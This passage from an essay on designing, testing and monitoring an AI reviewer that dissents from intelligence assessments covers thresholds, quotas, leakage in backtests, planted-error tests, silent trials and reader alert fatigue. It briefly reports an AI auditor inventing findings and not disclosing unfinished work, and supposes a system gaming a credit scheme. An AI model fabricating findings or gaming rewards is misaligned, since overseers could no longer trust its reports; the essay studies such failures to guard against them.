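A system that learned to maximise credits would also favour safe dissents over important ones. Warnings of unlikely disasters would do especially badly. If the draft puts the chance of an attack at 3% and the system puts it at 15%, there will usually be no attack even if the system's figure is exactly right. The agency could instead award credits for improvements in the Brier score. The system would lose about 0.02 if no attack came and gain about 0.22 if one did, so if the true chance were 15%, it would gain slightly on average. Weighting the credits by stakes would make it worth the risk to dissent on grave subjects.

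### Why rationed claims are easier to believe

Limits can make a claim more informative as well as rarer. Suppose a manager asks a department which of its 100 requests are urgent. If there is no penalty for calling a request urgent, the department will call them all urgent and the manager will learn nothing. But suppose she knows that about ten in 100 such requests are urgent, and tells the department to mark exactly ten. Marking a trivial request would then leave a serious one unmarked, so the department does best by choosing the ten that matter most.

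Matthew Jackson and Hugo Sonnenschein proved a general version of this in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (2007). When people's claims must match the frequencies expected in advance, the loss from their incentive to exaggerate shrinks towards zero as the number of similar, independent decisions grows.

The theorem applies to people who know their own preferences and would gain by overstating them. An AI reviewer has a comparable incentive only if its training rewards it for getting attention, which could happen if developers rewarded it whenever officials upheld a dissent. Limiting the number of dissents also doesn't make the system better at choosing which to register. If its stated confidence is as poor a guide as Tiwari and colleagues found, 20 dissents chosen by stated confidence would be right about as often as 20 chosen at random. It would be safer to rank dissents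 by the system's track record on each subject.

### Crises and quiet months

The theorem requires errors to be independent, and errors in intelligence aren't. When analysts share a mistaken assumption, as they did before the October 1973 war, the judgments that rest on it fail together. Suppose a crisis raises the monthly number of very grave disagreements from 22 to 80. A quota of 25 would keep 55 of them from officials just when the drafts were least reliable. Merging disagreements that share a premise would help, but a crisis can overturn several premises at once.

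Quiet months cause the opposite problem. In the example, the department has to use its label ten times even if only six requests are urgent, so four labels go to requests that aren't. An agency would likewise get unwarranted dissents if managers treated the quota as a target, or if unused dissents expired and the system learned to use them up. Harrison notes that the number of differing views at the NRC can rise or fall for good reasons or bad ones, so the count doesn't measure how well the procedure works. A quota should therefore be only a ceiling, and every dissent under it should still have to meet the threshold.

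A soft cap, which can be exceeded with approval, deals with the crisis. At the NRC, if a decision on a differing professional opinion will take longer than 135 business days, the responsible manager must ask the director of another office to approve an extension. An agency could similarly set a cap of 15 formal dissents a month and require a named official from outside the drafting office to approve each additional one and record why.

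The official might refuse too often, especially when she is busy or a dissent is embarrassing. The agency should record refusals as well, and include each refused dissent as a note in the product. It can later compare how often dissents above and below the cap prove right. If those above the cap are right just as often and exceptions occur in most months, the cap is too low. If they are usually wrong, the official is approving them too easily.

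### Where the 440 disagreements go

In the running example, 220 of the month's 440 disagreements have low stakes, 132 moderate, 66 high and 22 very high, and each has a 39% chance of being right. Even a note to the drafter would need a 55% chance of being right when the subject is as minor as a reshuffle, so the 220 low-stakes disagreements stay in the log. The other 220 go to drafters as notes. If 100 analysts share the work, each receives about two notes a month.

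Suppose again that drafters accept half of the correct notes and a tenth of the mistaken ones. That settles 56 disagreements. Of the 164 that remain, 98 have moderate stakes and go back to the log. A second reader studies the other 66, about three per working day.

Each of the 66 objections the drafter rejects has only a 26% chance of being right. That is too low for a note about a coup, which needs 29%, or a formal dissent about an attack, which needs at least 30%. Tiebreakers in Berger and colleagues' study sided with the AI 71% of the time when it was right and 53% when it was wrong. If second readers did the same, they would endorse about 38 of the 66, and 32% of those would be right, just enough for a note or a formal dissent in these cases. The second reader decides only whether officials see the objection, so the draft's answer doesn't change.

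| Where the disagreement ends up | Number a month | Of these, right |
|---|---|---|
| Log | 346 | 115 |
| Settled with the drafter | 56 | 43 |
| Note in the product | 28 | 9 |
| Formal dissent | 9 | 3 |

The numbers add up to 439 because of rounding. Drafters correct 43 errors that would otherwise have stayed in the log or gone to officials, but they also make 13 sound judgments worse. Officials receive nine formal dissents instead of 22. Of the eight or nine correct objections on the most serious subjects, drafters accept about four, officials receive three as formal dissents, and second readers wrongly stop one.

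Nine a month is well below a soft cap of 15, but it is about as many as State Department staff send through the Dissent Channel in a year. The result depends heavily on the second readers' accuracy, and the figure assumed for it comes from tasks unlike intelligence analysis. If they endorsed mistaken objections as readily as correct ones, the endorsed objections would still have only a 26% chance of being right, and none should go further.

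## Testing the dissent rate before use

The figure of nine formal dissents a month is based on invented numbers, and an agency could replace many of them with measurements before any official receives a dissent. It can replay old questions, plant errors in drafts and run the system silently beside its analysts. Mandel and Tetlock want agencies to test all new analytic methods similarly, first in experiments and then in the workplace, because a method that does well in a forecasting tournament may do worse in practice.

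### Replaying old questions

In a replay, the agency gives the system the reports that analysts had on some past date, then compares its forecasts with the drafts and with what happened. This produces results in days, but the system's training data may include the outcomes. Even if a draft is secret, newspapers cover events such as the fall of a government, and a model trained on that coverage has probably learned about them. Researchers call this problem *leakage*.

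A faint trace of the outcome is enough to spoil the test. Suppose a draft called a coup "unlikely" (20–45%) and an honest forecast by the system would have been 20%. There would have been no disagreement. The coup then took place, and traces of it in the training data move the system's forecast halfway to certainty, to 60%. The replay now credits the system with a correct dissent that it would never have made at the time. Its Brier score for the question falls from 0.64 to 0.16, which is three-quarters of the gain from remembering the coup perfectly. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, give the general formula:

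gain from leakage = b × w(2 − w),

where b is the Brier score of the honest forecast and w is the fraction of the distance to the true outcome that the forecast moves. Since b is largest when the outcome was a surprise, leakage helps most on the questions that fooled forecasters. Those are also the questions on which drafts tend to be wrong, so a replay can greatly exaggerate how many errors the system would have caught.

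Zhang and Stadie checked this by training two copies of a model on invented news about real forecasting questions, with the outcomes included for only one copy. With 64 documents per question, seeing the outcome improved the Brier score by 0.010 on the easiest fifth of questions and by 0.128 on the hardest fifth.

Zhang and Stadie show that the usual check for leakage, comparing a model's scores before and after its cutoff (the date its training data ends), doesn't work. Four of five leading models did significantly better on older questions than on newer ones, although every question had resolved after the model's cutoff. Their training data was more informative about the world near the cutoff than many months later. A sudden jump in scores at the cutoff is better evidence of leakage, because without leakage scores should decline gradually. Zhang and Stadie found such a jump for GPT-5.5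 by comparing its forecasts with those that related models had made before the outcomes were known.

It is simpler to use only questions that resolved after the model's release. According to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025), the official cutoff is a less reliable guide because some models seem to know about slightly later events. The selection of reports can also hint at later events. When Paleka and colleagues searched the web for "wuhan" and limited the results to pages from before December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became famous later. An agency's own archive, with a reliable date on every report, should be safer than a search engine.

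The choice of questions can also give away answers. If the question "Will this government fall before 2030?" already has a known answer in a 2026 replay, the government must have fallen, because a "no" can't be confirmed until 2030. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one well-known set had this flaw. The agency should use only questions whose deadlines have passed.

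An agency can use declassified estimates for the narrower purpose of checking whether the system splits a text into separate judgments and identifies the likelihood expressed in each. Old estimates suit this test because they contain the ambiguities of real papers. Dissent from the 2002 estimate on Iraq, however, would not measure any current model's foresight, because the model already knows how that estimate turned out.

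### Planting errors in drafts

When an agency plants the errors itself, it knows what the system should find. The audit *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) planted several kinds of error in scientific manuscripts. For example, it changed "performs comparably to prior methods" to "consistently surpasses all prior methods", and in other cases it altered a number or reversed a conclusion. An agency could take a draft intelligence assessment whose reports support "likely" and change the judgment to "unlikely", or edit the draft so that it counts two reports from one informant as independent.

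Errors of omission are harder to catch. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to eleven AI systems. The best system caught 71 and the worst caught 30. All eleven missed the same seven errors, which were all deletions, such as the removal of a statement that the researchers had reported every measure. The intelligence equivalent is a draft that leaves out an inconvenient report. A reviewer that answers the question from the reports before it reads the draft might catch more of these omissions, but the agency would have to test that.

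Litvak didn't measure false alarms, and they could change the ranking. GPT-5.5 without extended reasoning caught 66 errors and made 704 comments, while Claude Opus 4.6 caught 59 and made 310. Some of the additional comments may have been right, because the papers already had faults before Litvak altered them. Nobody checked them, so it is unclear which system would be the better reviewer.

Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, measured both kinds of mistake with separate tests. They built a checker on GPT-5 to find objective errors in published AI research. To measure recall, they planted 90 errors in copies of five papers, and the checker found 60% of them. To measure precision, they examined 316 errors that the checker had reported in 60 unaltered papers, and confirmed 263, or 83%. These were mistakes in formulas, tables and the like, which an expert can verify immediately,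 unlike a dissent about next year's election.

An agency should include many unaltered drafts among the altered ones and count how often the system objects to each kind. It shouldn't assume that the system's precision in the test will hold in real use, because precision depends on how many errors the agency planted. The reviewer that objects freely, whose precision is 25% in the running example, would score 75% in a test where half the drafts were wrong.

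The test also needs many unaltered drafts, preferably several hundred. If the system makes no false objections to 100 sound drafts, its true rate of false objections could still be as high as about 3%. (A rule of thumb puts the upper limit at 3 ÷ n after n cases without a mistake.) With 1,800 sound drafts a month, that would be 54 false objections. Experts should review each apparent false objection in the test, in case the system has found a natural error that everyone else missed.

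The agency should run the test at the volume it expects in practice. Parekh, Ravinder and colleagues (2026), in *When Auditors Fabricate*, planted absurd content in 60 documents and asked Gemini 3.0 Pro to find it. The model found 50% of it when reading one document at a time and 60% in small batches, but only 2.8% in large batches. It invented findings in the same style, including a "telepathic squirrel" that appeared in none of the documents, and didn't report that it had failed to finish. Parekh and colleagues recommend small batches and an automatic check of every finding against the source text. An agency should adopt both, because an invented quotation in a formal dissent would do lasting damage to the system's reputation.

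Planted errors test whether the system can recognise a judgment that its evidence doesn't support. They can't test foresight, since a badly argued forecast may come true. They may also differ from the errors analysts really make, a limitation Litvak acknowledges in his own work.

### Running the system in silence

Hospitals often test an AI tool in a *silent trial*, running it on current patients without showing its output to the people treating them. An agency could do the same for several months. The system would read each incoming draft and record what it would have sent, to whom and at which tier, without showing any of this to drafters or officials. Outcomes could not leak into the test because they would not have happened yet, and the drafts would contain real errors in their usual proportions.

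A silent trial can expose failures that earlier tests missed. Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022), in *The silent trial*, describe an AI model that predicted from ultrasound images which infants' kidneys had an obstruction needing surgery. They measured how well it ranked obstructed kidneys above the rest, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. The model scored 0.90 on held-out images from its original collection. In a silent trial on 523 new kidneys, it scored 0.50 and classified every kidney as obstructed.

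The new patients were younger on average, so the team first suspected a difference in the patients, but adjusting for age and for which kidney was affected barely helped. Most of the problem came from the file format, because the original images were JPEGs and the new ones were not. Saving the new images as JPEGs raised the score to about 0.85, and a retrained model scored about 0.91 in a second silent trial. Scanned cables or a new report template could cause a similar problem for an AI reviewer, leading it to object to everything until somebody noticed.

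Researchers often don't check whether the tool was right, which is the most valuable part of a silent trial. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* covers 75 studies and reports that far more of them gave technical scores than checked the tool's output against what was true of the patients on site. An agency that only counted the silent system's dissents would learn its dissent rate but not whether that rate was good.

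Withholding the system's dissents during the trial also avoids a problem with Colby's Alert Memoranda, where a warning that averts a crisis looks like a false alarm. Nobody can act on a dissent they haven't seen, so the system's warnings can't change the outcomes, although the analysts' warnings still can. Because nobody reads the dissents, the trial can't show how readers will respond to them.

If the system logs a warning that an attack will happen next week, staying silent about it is hard to defend. The agency should name an official in advance who will read the most serious entries and can pass them on. It should score those cases separately.

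### Choosing between two thresholds

These tests show how many correct and mistaken dissents each threshold would produce. The results are often plotted as precision against recall, with one point for each threshold. Suppose the agency sorts the system's 440 monthly disagreements by how likely each is to be right. At a 30% threshold, the system would dissent 250 times and be right 120 times, for a precision of 48% and a recall of 60%. At a 50% threshold, it would dissent 120 times and be right 80 times, raising precision to 67% but lowering recall to 40%.

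If one system's curve lies above another's everywhere, that system is better at every level of recall. The best point on a single curve depends on how much harm a mistaken dissent does compared with the good a correct one does, and the plot doesn't measure either.

Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, devised a method for medical tests that takes this into account. It calculates a *net benefit*:

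net benefit = (correct dissents ÷ n) − (mistaken dissents ÷ n) × t ÷ (1 − t),

where n is the number of judgments and t is the threshold from the stakes formula. The weight t ÷ (1 − t) is the share of a correct dissent that each mistaken one cancels.

The threshold was 46% for a coup, so each mistaken dissent cancels 0.84 of a correct one. It was 17% for an attack on the country's own forces, so each mistaken dissent cancels only 0.20 of a correct one. The table applies both weights to the same month of 2,000 judgments, as if all of them had the same stakes. It omits the division by n, so the last two columns are in units of one correct dissent.

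| Policy | Correct dissents | Mistaken dissents | Net benefit, coup | Net benefit, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dissent from nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Minimum of 50% | 80 | 40 | 46 | 72 |
| Minimum of 30% | 120 | 130 | 11 | 94 |
| Dissent from everything | 200 | 1,800 | −1,316 | −165 |

Lowering the minimum to 30% adds 130 dissents, of which 40, or 31%, are right. A dissent on a coup needs a 46% chance of being right to be worth making, so the higher minimum is much better for coups, even though it gives up those 40 correct dissents. A dissent on an attack needs only a 17% chance, so the lower minimum is better for attacks. The two policies are equally good when t is 31%. An agency that is unsure of its weights can therefore ask officials the simpler question of whether they would want to see a dissent with a 31% chance of being right.

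The first and last rows matter because a system can look accurate and still be worse than having no system. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* describes comparing a medical test with treating everyone and with treating no one, over a range of values of t. If the lower minimum had produced 150 mistaken dissents on coups instead of 130, its net benefit would have been negative, and the agency would have done better to leave the system switched off.

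### Why estimates have no batting average

All of these calculations assume that somebody can tell which drafts were right. Trainees used to ask Abbot Smith, who worked on National Intelligence Estimates, what the estimators' score was. He tried to calculate it and gave up. In *On The Accuracy Of National Intelligence Estimates* (Smith, 1969), he explains why this "proved to be impossible".

One obstacle was the number of judgments, at least 25,000 in less than twenty years. Most were also too easy to be worth counting, and Smith compared an average that included them to that of a major league team playing amateurs on a sandlot. Many others could not be checked. Analysts might judge that a foreign leader was in serious trouble, and if he survived, nobody could tell whether the trouble had been real. Or they might predict how other countries would respond to an American action that never took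 place.

Even a clear outcome didn't always show whether an estimate had been right. If an event that the estimate called probable didn't happen, the estimate might have been mistaken, or unlucky, or so persuasive that the government acted to prevent the event. The September 1962 estimate discussed at length the possibility that the Soviets would put missiles in Cuba and, according to Smith, never explicitly called it improbable. Readers still got the impression that the Soviets wouldn't do it, and Robert Kennedy later wrote that the estimate had ruled it out "without reservation".

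Some of these obstacles are smaller for an AI reviewer. Easy judgments mostly drop out because the system and the drafter agree on them. With many forecasts, Brier scores account for probable events that don't happen, since a forecaster who says 60% isn't expected to be right every time. The system can also disagree only with a judgment that states an event, a deadline and a likelihood, so the Cuba estimate would have had to state all three.

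Forecasts that meet those conditions are easy to score. According to *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, the intelligence agencies' research arm ran tournaments on hundreds of such questions from 2011 to 2015, including some about naval clashes in the South China Sea, and scored the answers with the Brier rule. But a conditional forecast can be scored only if its condition comes about, and a judgment about the present, such as whether a country has chemical weapons, can be scored only if inspectors or defectors later settle it.

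In the Canadian records that Mandel and Barnes studied, about 60% of judgments were unconditional forecasts, and about a fifth of the numerical ones had no clear outcome. If those proportions hold elsewhere, an agency will be able to check slightly less than half of its judgments against events within a reasonable time.

### Grading what events can't settle

Experts can grade the rest by asking which side had the better case. American intelligence first tried to grade analysis systematically in the 1970s. Marchio describes how the Product Review Division, an office of 13 people, spent two months in late 1974 reviewing current intelligence articles. One summary of the review covered 99 articles, more than half of which were rated "marginal" or "filler". The reviewers also found overstatement, dubious sources and titles that the text didn't support. They graded usefulness and workmanship, not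 whether the articles had turned out to be true.

The division published its findings in a journal that lasted three issues. An official in one of the agencies under review asked, "Who are all these anonymous people?" The division's deputy chief wrote that his staff were as welcome in some quarters as tax collectors. The effort ended in 1976 after 20 months, when its main supporters had moved on. In January 1976, the Defense Intelligence Agency began putting percentages in some products, which would have made scoring easier, but that experiment was also short-lived. By 1978, an internal report found that the agencies had no common system for evaluating their products. Analysts may also resent having their work compared with a machine's, so it would help to recruit panel members they respect and to name them.

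A single grader isn't enough. The editorial *Judgment and Decision Making Under Uncertainty* summarises a study by Marcoci and colleagues in which individuals applied the American analytic standards to intelligence products. The individuals' ratings agreed poorly with one another, and only groups of three or more produced reliable ratings.

For each disagreement, three experts from outside the drafting office could read the reports that existed at the time and a short argument for each judgment, without knowing which was the machine's. They would say which judgment the evidence supported better and how sure they were. The arguments should be similar in style and length, or the experts may recognise the machine's prose. The agency should include some disagreements that events have since settled but whose outcomes the experts don't know. If the judgments the experts prefer in those cases prove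 right no more often than the ones they reject, their grades measure persuasiveness, and the agency shouldn't use them to choose a threshold.

The agency should also have the panel grade the reasoning in dissents that events do settle. Suppose the system misreads a report about a troop rotation, concludes that a coup is likely and dissents. A coup follows, but naval officers carry it out and the troop rotation had nothing to do with it. The dissent counts as correct, even though the same misreading will produce a mistaken one next time. Or suppose the system dissents from a reassuring judgment because all three sources for it are relatives of the president. If the judgment turns out to be right, the dissent counts as a mistake, though most officials would have wanted to read it.

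Over hundreds of cases, outcomes are the better measure of precision because luck averages out. For any single dissent, the quality of the reasoning is usually more informative. The agency should grade the two separately, because a combined score would not distinguish a careless system that was lucky from a careful one that was unlucky.

### How many dissents it takes

Formal dissents are too rare to test a threshold. The number of resolved cases needed to estimate a precision is

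n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) ÷ m²,

where p is the precision, m is the margin of error and 1.96 is the figure for 95% confidence. For a precision near 50% and a margin of ten percentage points, n is 3.84 × 0.25 ÷ 0.01, or 96. A channel that carried nine dissents a year, like the State Department's, would take more than ten years to produce them. A margin of five points would take 384 cases and over forty years.

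The AI reviewer in the running example makes nine formal dissents a month. If events settle about half of them, collecting 96 resolved cases would take nearly two years, plus the wait for the last ones to be settled. By then the agency would probably have replaced the model.

Testing therefore has to use every disagreement in the log. At 440 a month, with about half scorable, the system would produce 96 usable cases in two weeks. The agency would need more than that, because several disagreements may depend on the same event even after it has merged those that share a premise. If disagreements come in groups of k and the results within a group have a correlation of r, the agency should multiply the number of cases by 1 + (k − 1)r. With groups of four and a correlation of 0.5, it would need 240 cases, which would take a little over a month to collect.

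Another weakness of the log is that most of its disagreements would never have become formal dissents. In the running example, the system is right in 39% of all its disagreements but in only about 32% of its formal dissents, because drafters have already accepted many of its best objections. The gap could be wider on grave subjects, where analysts probably take more care over their drafts. If 95% of those drafts are right, instead of 90%, a system with 85% accuracy and independent errors would be right in only 23% of its disagreements about them. The log can also make formal dissents look worse than they are, because they have to meet a higher standard of confidence than other disagreements.

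Part of the remedy is giving more weight to the disagreements that most resemble formal dissents. Suppose the system is right in 45% of low-stakes disagreements and 33% of the others, and each group makes up half of the log. The overall figure is 39%, but if no low-stakes disagreement can become a formal dissent, 33% is the better guide. Narrowing the group further makes the figure more relevant but less certain. The system has only 22 very high-stakes disagreements a month, so collecting 96 that can be scored would take about nine months.

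Weighting can't reproduce the effect of drafters and second readers, because they don't see the objections during a silent trial. The agency could estimate that effect by giving a random sample of the logged objections to analysts from another team, who would accept or reject each one as the drafters might. The rejected objections would then go to second readers. The sample has to be random because people choosing the objections would pick the interesting ones.

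Early results can mislead too. Short-range forecasts resolve first, so the first scores come mostly from them, and the system may be better or worse at those than at longer-range ones. Some questions also resolve sooner with one outcome than with another. A disagreement over whether a government will fall this year can be settled in March if it falls, but not until December if it survives. Scores from the spring would therefore include too many governments that fell, which would make a system that tends to predict trouble look more accurate than it is. The agency can avoid this by scoring all disagreements with the same deadline together, once that deadline has passed.

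## Monitoring the rate in use and adjusting it

Once drafters and officials start receiving dissents, the agency should keep scoring every disagreement in the log and also record what readers do with each dissent. Readers can gradually stop paying attention even if the system is right as often as before.

### What readers do with a dissent

Software can record whether a reader opened a dissent and how long it stayed on the screen. *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs* used such records to trace what doctors did after opening an alert. But opening rates are easy to misread. *Systematic review of patient safety interventions in dentistry* describes a trial that prompted dentists to look up guidelines for patients with conditions such as diabetes. The dentists opened the guidelines more often for six months, but by 18 months the rate had returned to its starting level. They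 may have lost interest or learned what the guidelines said.

Reading time is ambiguous too. In the clinics covered by *Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools*, staff spent about as long postponing a screening reminder (52 seconds per visit) as completing one (53 seconds). Very short times are more informative, because nobody can weigh an argument about a coup in five seconds. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* cites a hospital system where interruptions averaged about that long, with 53,106 a month taking up about 71 hours of staff time.

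The agency should count the time a dissent takes from everyone who sees it, including people who don't have to act on it. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) reports that code reviews at Meta took longer when reviewers were shown AI-written fixes. Meta solved the problem by collapsing the fixes on the reviewers' screens.

A reply to the argument is a better sign of attention, though many readers don't reply. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) covers 54,713 comments that three AI tools made on programmers' code. Programmers marked between 55% and 73% of them as resolved, depending on the tool. Only 1,056 of the 15,652 unresolved comments drew a reply. The researchers sampled 470 of these discussions and found that in 114 the programmer had accepted the comment without marking it as resolved.

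Drafters in the tiered scheme must give a reason when they accept or reject a note, so the agency can sort the reasons. Some drafters will dispute the evidence, some will cite a report the system hasn't read, and some will write only "noted" or "disagree". If these one-word replies become more common, drafters are probably reading the notes less carefully.

The agency also needs to know whether the judgment changed. An edit to the disputed sentence doesn't prove that it did, since a drafter could replace "unlikely" with "improbable", which means the same. Alenezi (2026), in *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*, tested a rule that treats a comment on code as resolved once the lines it refers to have changed. In invented revision histories of small programs, the rule wrongly marked the problem as resolved in 73% of the cases where it remained. Some problems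 also came back after a later edit. The AI reviewer should therefore compare its estimate with the probability and confidence in the final text, and check again when the agency's next paper on the subject appears.

### Why override and acceptance rates mislead

Doctors who override an alert sometimes act on it later. Vanderbilt University Hospital in Nashville used alerts that warned doctors when a patient's kidneys were failing and a drug might be dangerous or need a lower dose. Doctors overrode 82% of the alerts at first but changed or stopped 47% of the drugs within 24 hours, according to *JAMIA*, HealthExec's news report on the study.

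Acceptance can be just as misleading. At a hospital in Seoul, doctors often withdrew a prescription after an alert and then issued the same one again within 48 hours. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022) counted these cases as overrides and found an override rate of 92.9%. The team's earlier study, which relied on the software's logs, found a rate of 61.9%. Part of the difference arose because the later study selected alerts that doctors often override.

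Even a lasting change doesn't prove that the alert caused it. *Achieving Medication Safety During Acute Kidney Injury* gives a fuller account of the Vanderbilt study, McCoy (2010), and includes alerts that kidney specialists later judged inappropriate. Doctors eventually changed or stopped the drug after 80% of the inappropriate alerts and 80% of the appropriate ones. Doctors adjust doses and end treatments for many reasons. They acted faster on the appropriate alerts, responding within 24 hours to 53% of them and 34% of the others. Analysts also revise drafts for reasons unrelated to a dissent.

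Whether people act on a comment also depends on who reads it and on its format. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025) reports that newcomers to a project acted on 16% of valid comments and the most experienced contributors on 3.3%. In Cynthia and colleagues' data, the best predictor of whether programmers would resolve a comment was whether it included code they could apply directly. An agency's acceptance rate could therefore fall because senior analysts replaced junior ones, or rise because the notes became easier to copy into a draft.

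Obeying an alert can also do harm. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* mentions one so hard to bypass that it seriously delayed some patients' treatment. A formal dissent would have a similar effect if it held up an urgent warning until somebody answered the dissent.

### Grading each dissent and each response

Medical researchers have studied alarm fatigue for years without agreeing on how to measure it. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews of alerts to doctors. Only one gave a working definition of alarm fatigue, and it used the number of alerts as a stand-in for fatigue. Twelve reported the number of alerts, ten reported override rates, and only three reported whether the overrides were appropriate.

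Ray and colleagues recommend looking for a significant, sustained fall in the rate of appropriate responses from an established baseline, after allowing for other influences. They add that this measure still needs testing. Its advantage is that it counts dismissing a bad alert as an appropriate response.

Experts have to decide which alerts and responses were appropriate. At Vanderbilt, two kidney specialists reviewed 487 alerts, and a third helped settle disagreements. They judged 391 of the alerts (80%) appropriate. Doctors responded inappropriately to 82 alerts (17%), of which 74 were appropriate alerts that they should have handled differently, mostly by changing or stopping a drug. Park and colleagues graded 382 alerts in Seoul in a similar way.

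| Hospital | Alert | Appropriate response | Inappropriate response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanderbilt | Appropriate | 317 | 74 |
| Vanderbilt | Inappropriate | 88 | 8 |
| Seoul | Appropriate | 13 | 15 |
| Seoul | Inappropriate | 340 | 8 |

The Seoul reviewers couldn't decide about six more responses. When an alert was appropriate, doctors in Seoul responded well only 46% of the time, compared with 81% at Vanderbilt. Their overall rate of appropriate responses was higher, at 92% compared with 83%, but nearly all of their alerts were bad, and ignoring a bad alert is easy. Alarm fatigue would produce this pattern, although the 46% figure rests on 28 alerts and the two systems differed in other ways.

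An agency should track the response to sound dissents separately. Each month, a panel would grade a random sample of dissents. It would first decide whether the evidence available at the time supported the dissent, and then whether the reader responded well. A reader responds well to a sound dissent by changing the judgment or by giving a reason that answers the argument. The agency would have these grades within weeks, while it can take months to learn the outcomes.

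Such grades are imprecise. The Vanderbilt specialists agreed on 85% of the alerts and 78% of the responses, with kappas of only 0.46 and 0.37, even after several practice rounds and written instructions. They disagreed partly because some tolerated more risk than others. The agency can check whether its panel is becoming stricter or more lenient by mixing some of the previous quarter's cases into each new sample.

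### Sending half of the borderline cases

An experiment can show what would have happened if the system had not formally dissented, which grading can't. In the earlier example, a formal dissent about a coup needed at least a 46% chance of being right. The system can't reliably tell a 42% chance from a 50% chance, so little is lost by sending a random half of the disagreements in that range as formal dissents and leaving the rest in the log.

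Hospitals already test alerts this way. In *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts*, the software showed doctors a kidney alert for a random half of patients and silently logged it for the others. The trial had more than 5,000 participants (Zoler, 2022, *EHR alerts flag acute kidney injury and avert progression*). Doctors who saw the alerts stopped more of the risky drugs, and one subgroup of patients had better outcomes.

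Suppose the agency sends 60 borderline dissents about coups and logs another 60 without sending them, and 25 of the drafts in each group prove wrong. Analysts correct 11 of the 25 when the system dissents and five when it doesn't. Sending the dissents therefore led to six more corrections, or 24% of the wrong drafts. The threshold formula was based on readers acting on 30%. At 24%, the benefit of a correct dissent falls from 30 to 24, and the threshold rises from 46% to 16 ÷ 29, or 55%. A difference of six could easily be due to chance, so the agency would need to pool several such groups or run the experiment on notes to drafters, which are far more common.

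The logged half also helps in assessing warnings that prevent the event they predict. If coups follow logged warnings more often than equally confident warnings that officials received, some of the warnings officials received probably helped prevent coups. Coups are so rare that this difference could take many years to detect.

If extra dissents tire a reader, she pays less attention to all of them, and randomly choosing which disagreements to send and which only to log won't reveal this. To measure it, the agency has to randomise readers. *A multi-site randomized trial of a clinical decision support intervention* did this by showing an alert to some clinicians and hiding it from others. An agency could send more notes to half of its drafting teams and compare how the two groups respond to the notes that both would have received anyway. *Applying A/B Testing to Clinical Decision Support*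 (Austrian, Mendoza and colleagues, 2021) describes using quick randomised tests to improve the design of alerts, and the same method would work for the wording of notes.

The agency should never experiment with a disagreement if the stakes are very high, lives could be lost, or the case is clearly above the threshold. That leaves cases where informed people don't know whether sending the dissent would help.

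Even then, as in the silent trial, the agency needs an official who can release a withheld disagreement. That official should work outside the drafting office and read every case the same day. The agency should still count a released dissent as part of the logged half. Otherwise, releases would remove the most alarming cases from that half and make withholding look safer than it is. If new reporting lifts a withheld disagreement above the range, the system should send it at once.

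Readers should know the experiment is running, and someone independent should approve the plan. *Generating evidence using electronic alerts during routine care* describes a trial that ran entirely through a London hospital's records system. It still had ethics committee approval and a patient consent procedure, and the researchers tested the alerts in stages.

### Checking that readers still pay attention

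Airports test screeners' attention directly, using software that adds images of guns, knives and bombs to the X-rays of real bags. When a screener presses a button to report a threat, she learns immediately whether the image was planted. If it was, she examines the bag again without it. The images also give screeners practice, since people are more likely to miss things they rarely see.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners at a European airport saw over four years, on about 3% of bags. Screeners who caught more of the planted images were also more likely to catch real prohibited items that testers tried to smuggle through. About 100 images per screener were enough for a usable first indication of who was better, provided the images weren't too easy. Scores with consequences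 for the individual needed more images, with an average of 481 for the most demanding standard. The scores became less informative as the average success rate approached 90%. In earlier research, screeners found about a third of such images unrealistic.

At the airport's rate, an analyst who receives two notes a month would get a planted one only about every 17 months, so the agency should score offices instead of individual analysts. Adding 22 planted notes a month to the usual 220 would give 66 a quarter, enough to measure an office's success rate to within about 12 percentage points.

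A planted note with an obvious flaw, such as a citation to a report that contradicts it, would catch drafters who accept everything. It would miss tired drafters, who reject everything and so pass the test. To catch them, the agency also needs notes that deserve acceptance. It could have an experienced editor find real mistakes in drafts and send the corrections under the system's name. For second readers, it could mix in old disagreements with known outcomes from another office.

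The agency should tell the reader about a planted note as soon as she answers, and always before the paper goes out. It should never plant a dissent among those sent to officials, because an official might act on it. A few people should control the planted notes and keep a complete list of them. *Follow-up Audit of Deployment of Explosives Detection Equipment* (1999) found that the American aviation regulator had introduced planted images without proper instructions, password controls or guidance on settings.

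### When to change the rate

The agency should look at the figures every month but change thresholds no more than once a quarter, except in an emergency. The first quarter of live use, with thresholds fixed, can provide the baseline. A simple warning limit for the response to sound dissents is

limit = b − 2 × √(b(1 − b) ÷ n),

where b is the baseline share of good responses and n is the number of sound dissents in the month's graded sample. If the baseline is 50% and the sample contains 40 sound dissents, the limit is 34%. Chance alone would push one month in about 40 below it. One month below the limit is a reason to investigate, and two in a row are a reason to act.

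What to change depends on which other figures have moved.

| What the agency sees | Likely problem | First step |
|---|---|---|
| Response to sound dissents falls on all subjects while precision holds | Too many dissents | Raise thresholds, starting with the lowest stakes |
| Response falls on one subject only | Distrust or unclear notes on that subject | Check precision there and rewrite the notes |
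| Precision falls | A worse system or better drafts | Recheck calibration before changing the volume |
| Response holds, but many serious errors stay in the log | Too few dissents | Lower the thresholds for those subjects |

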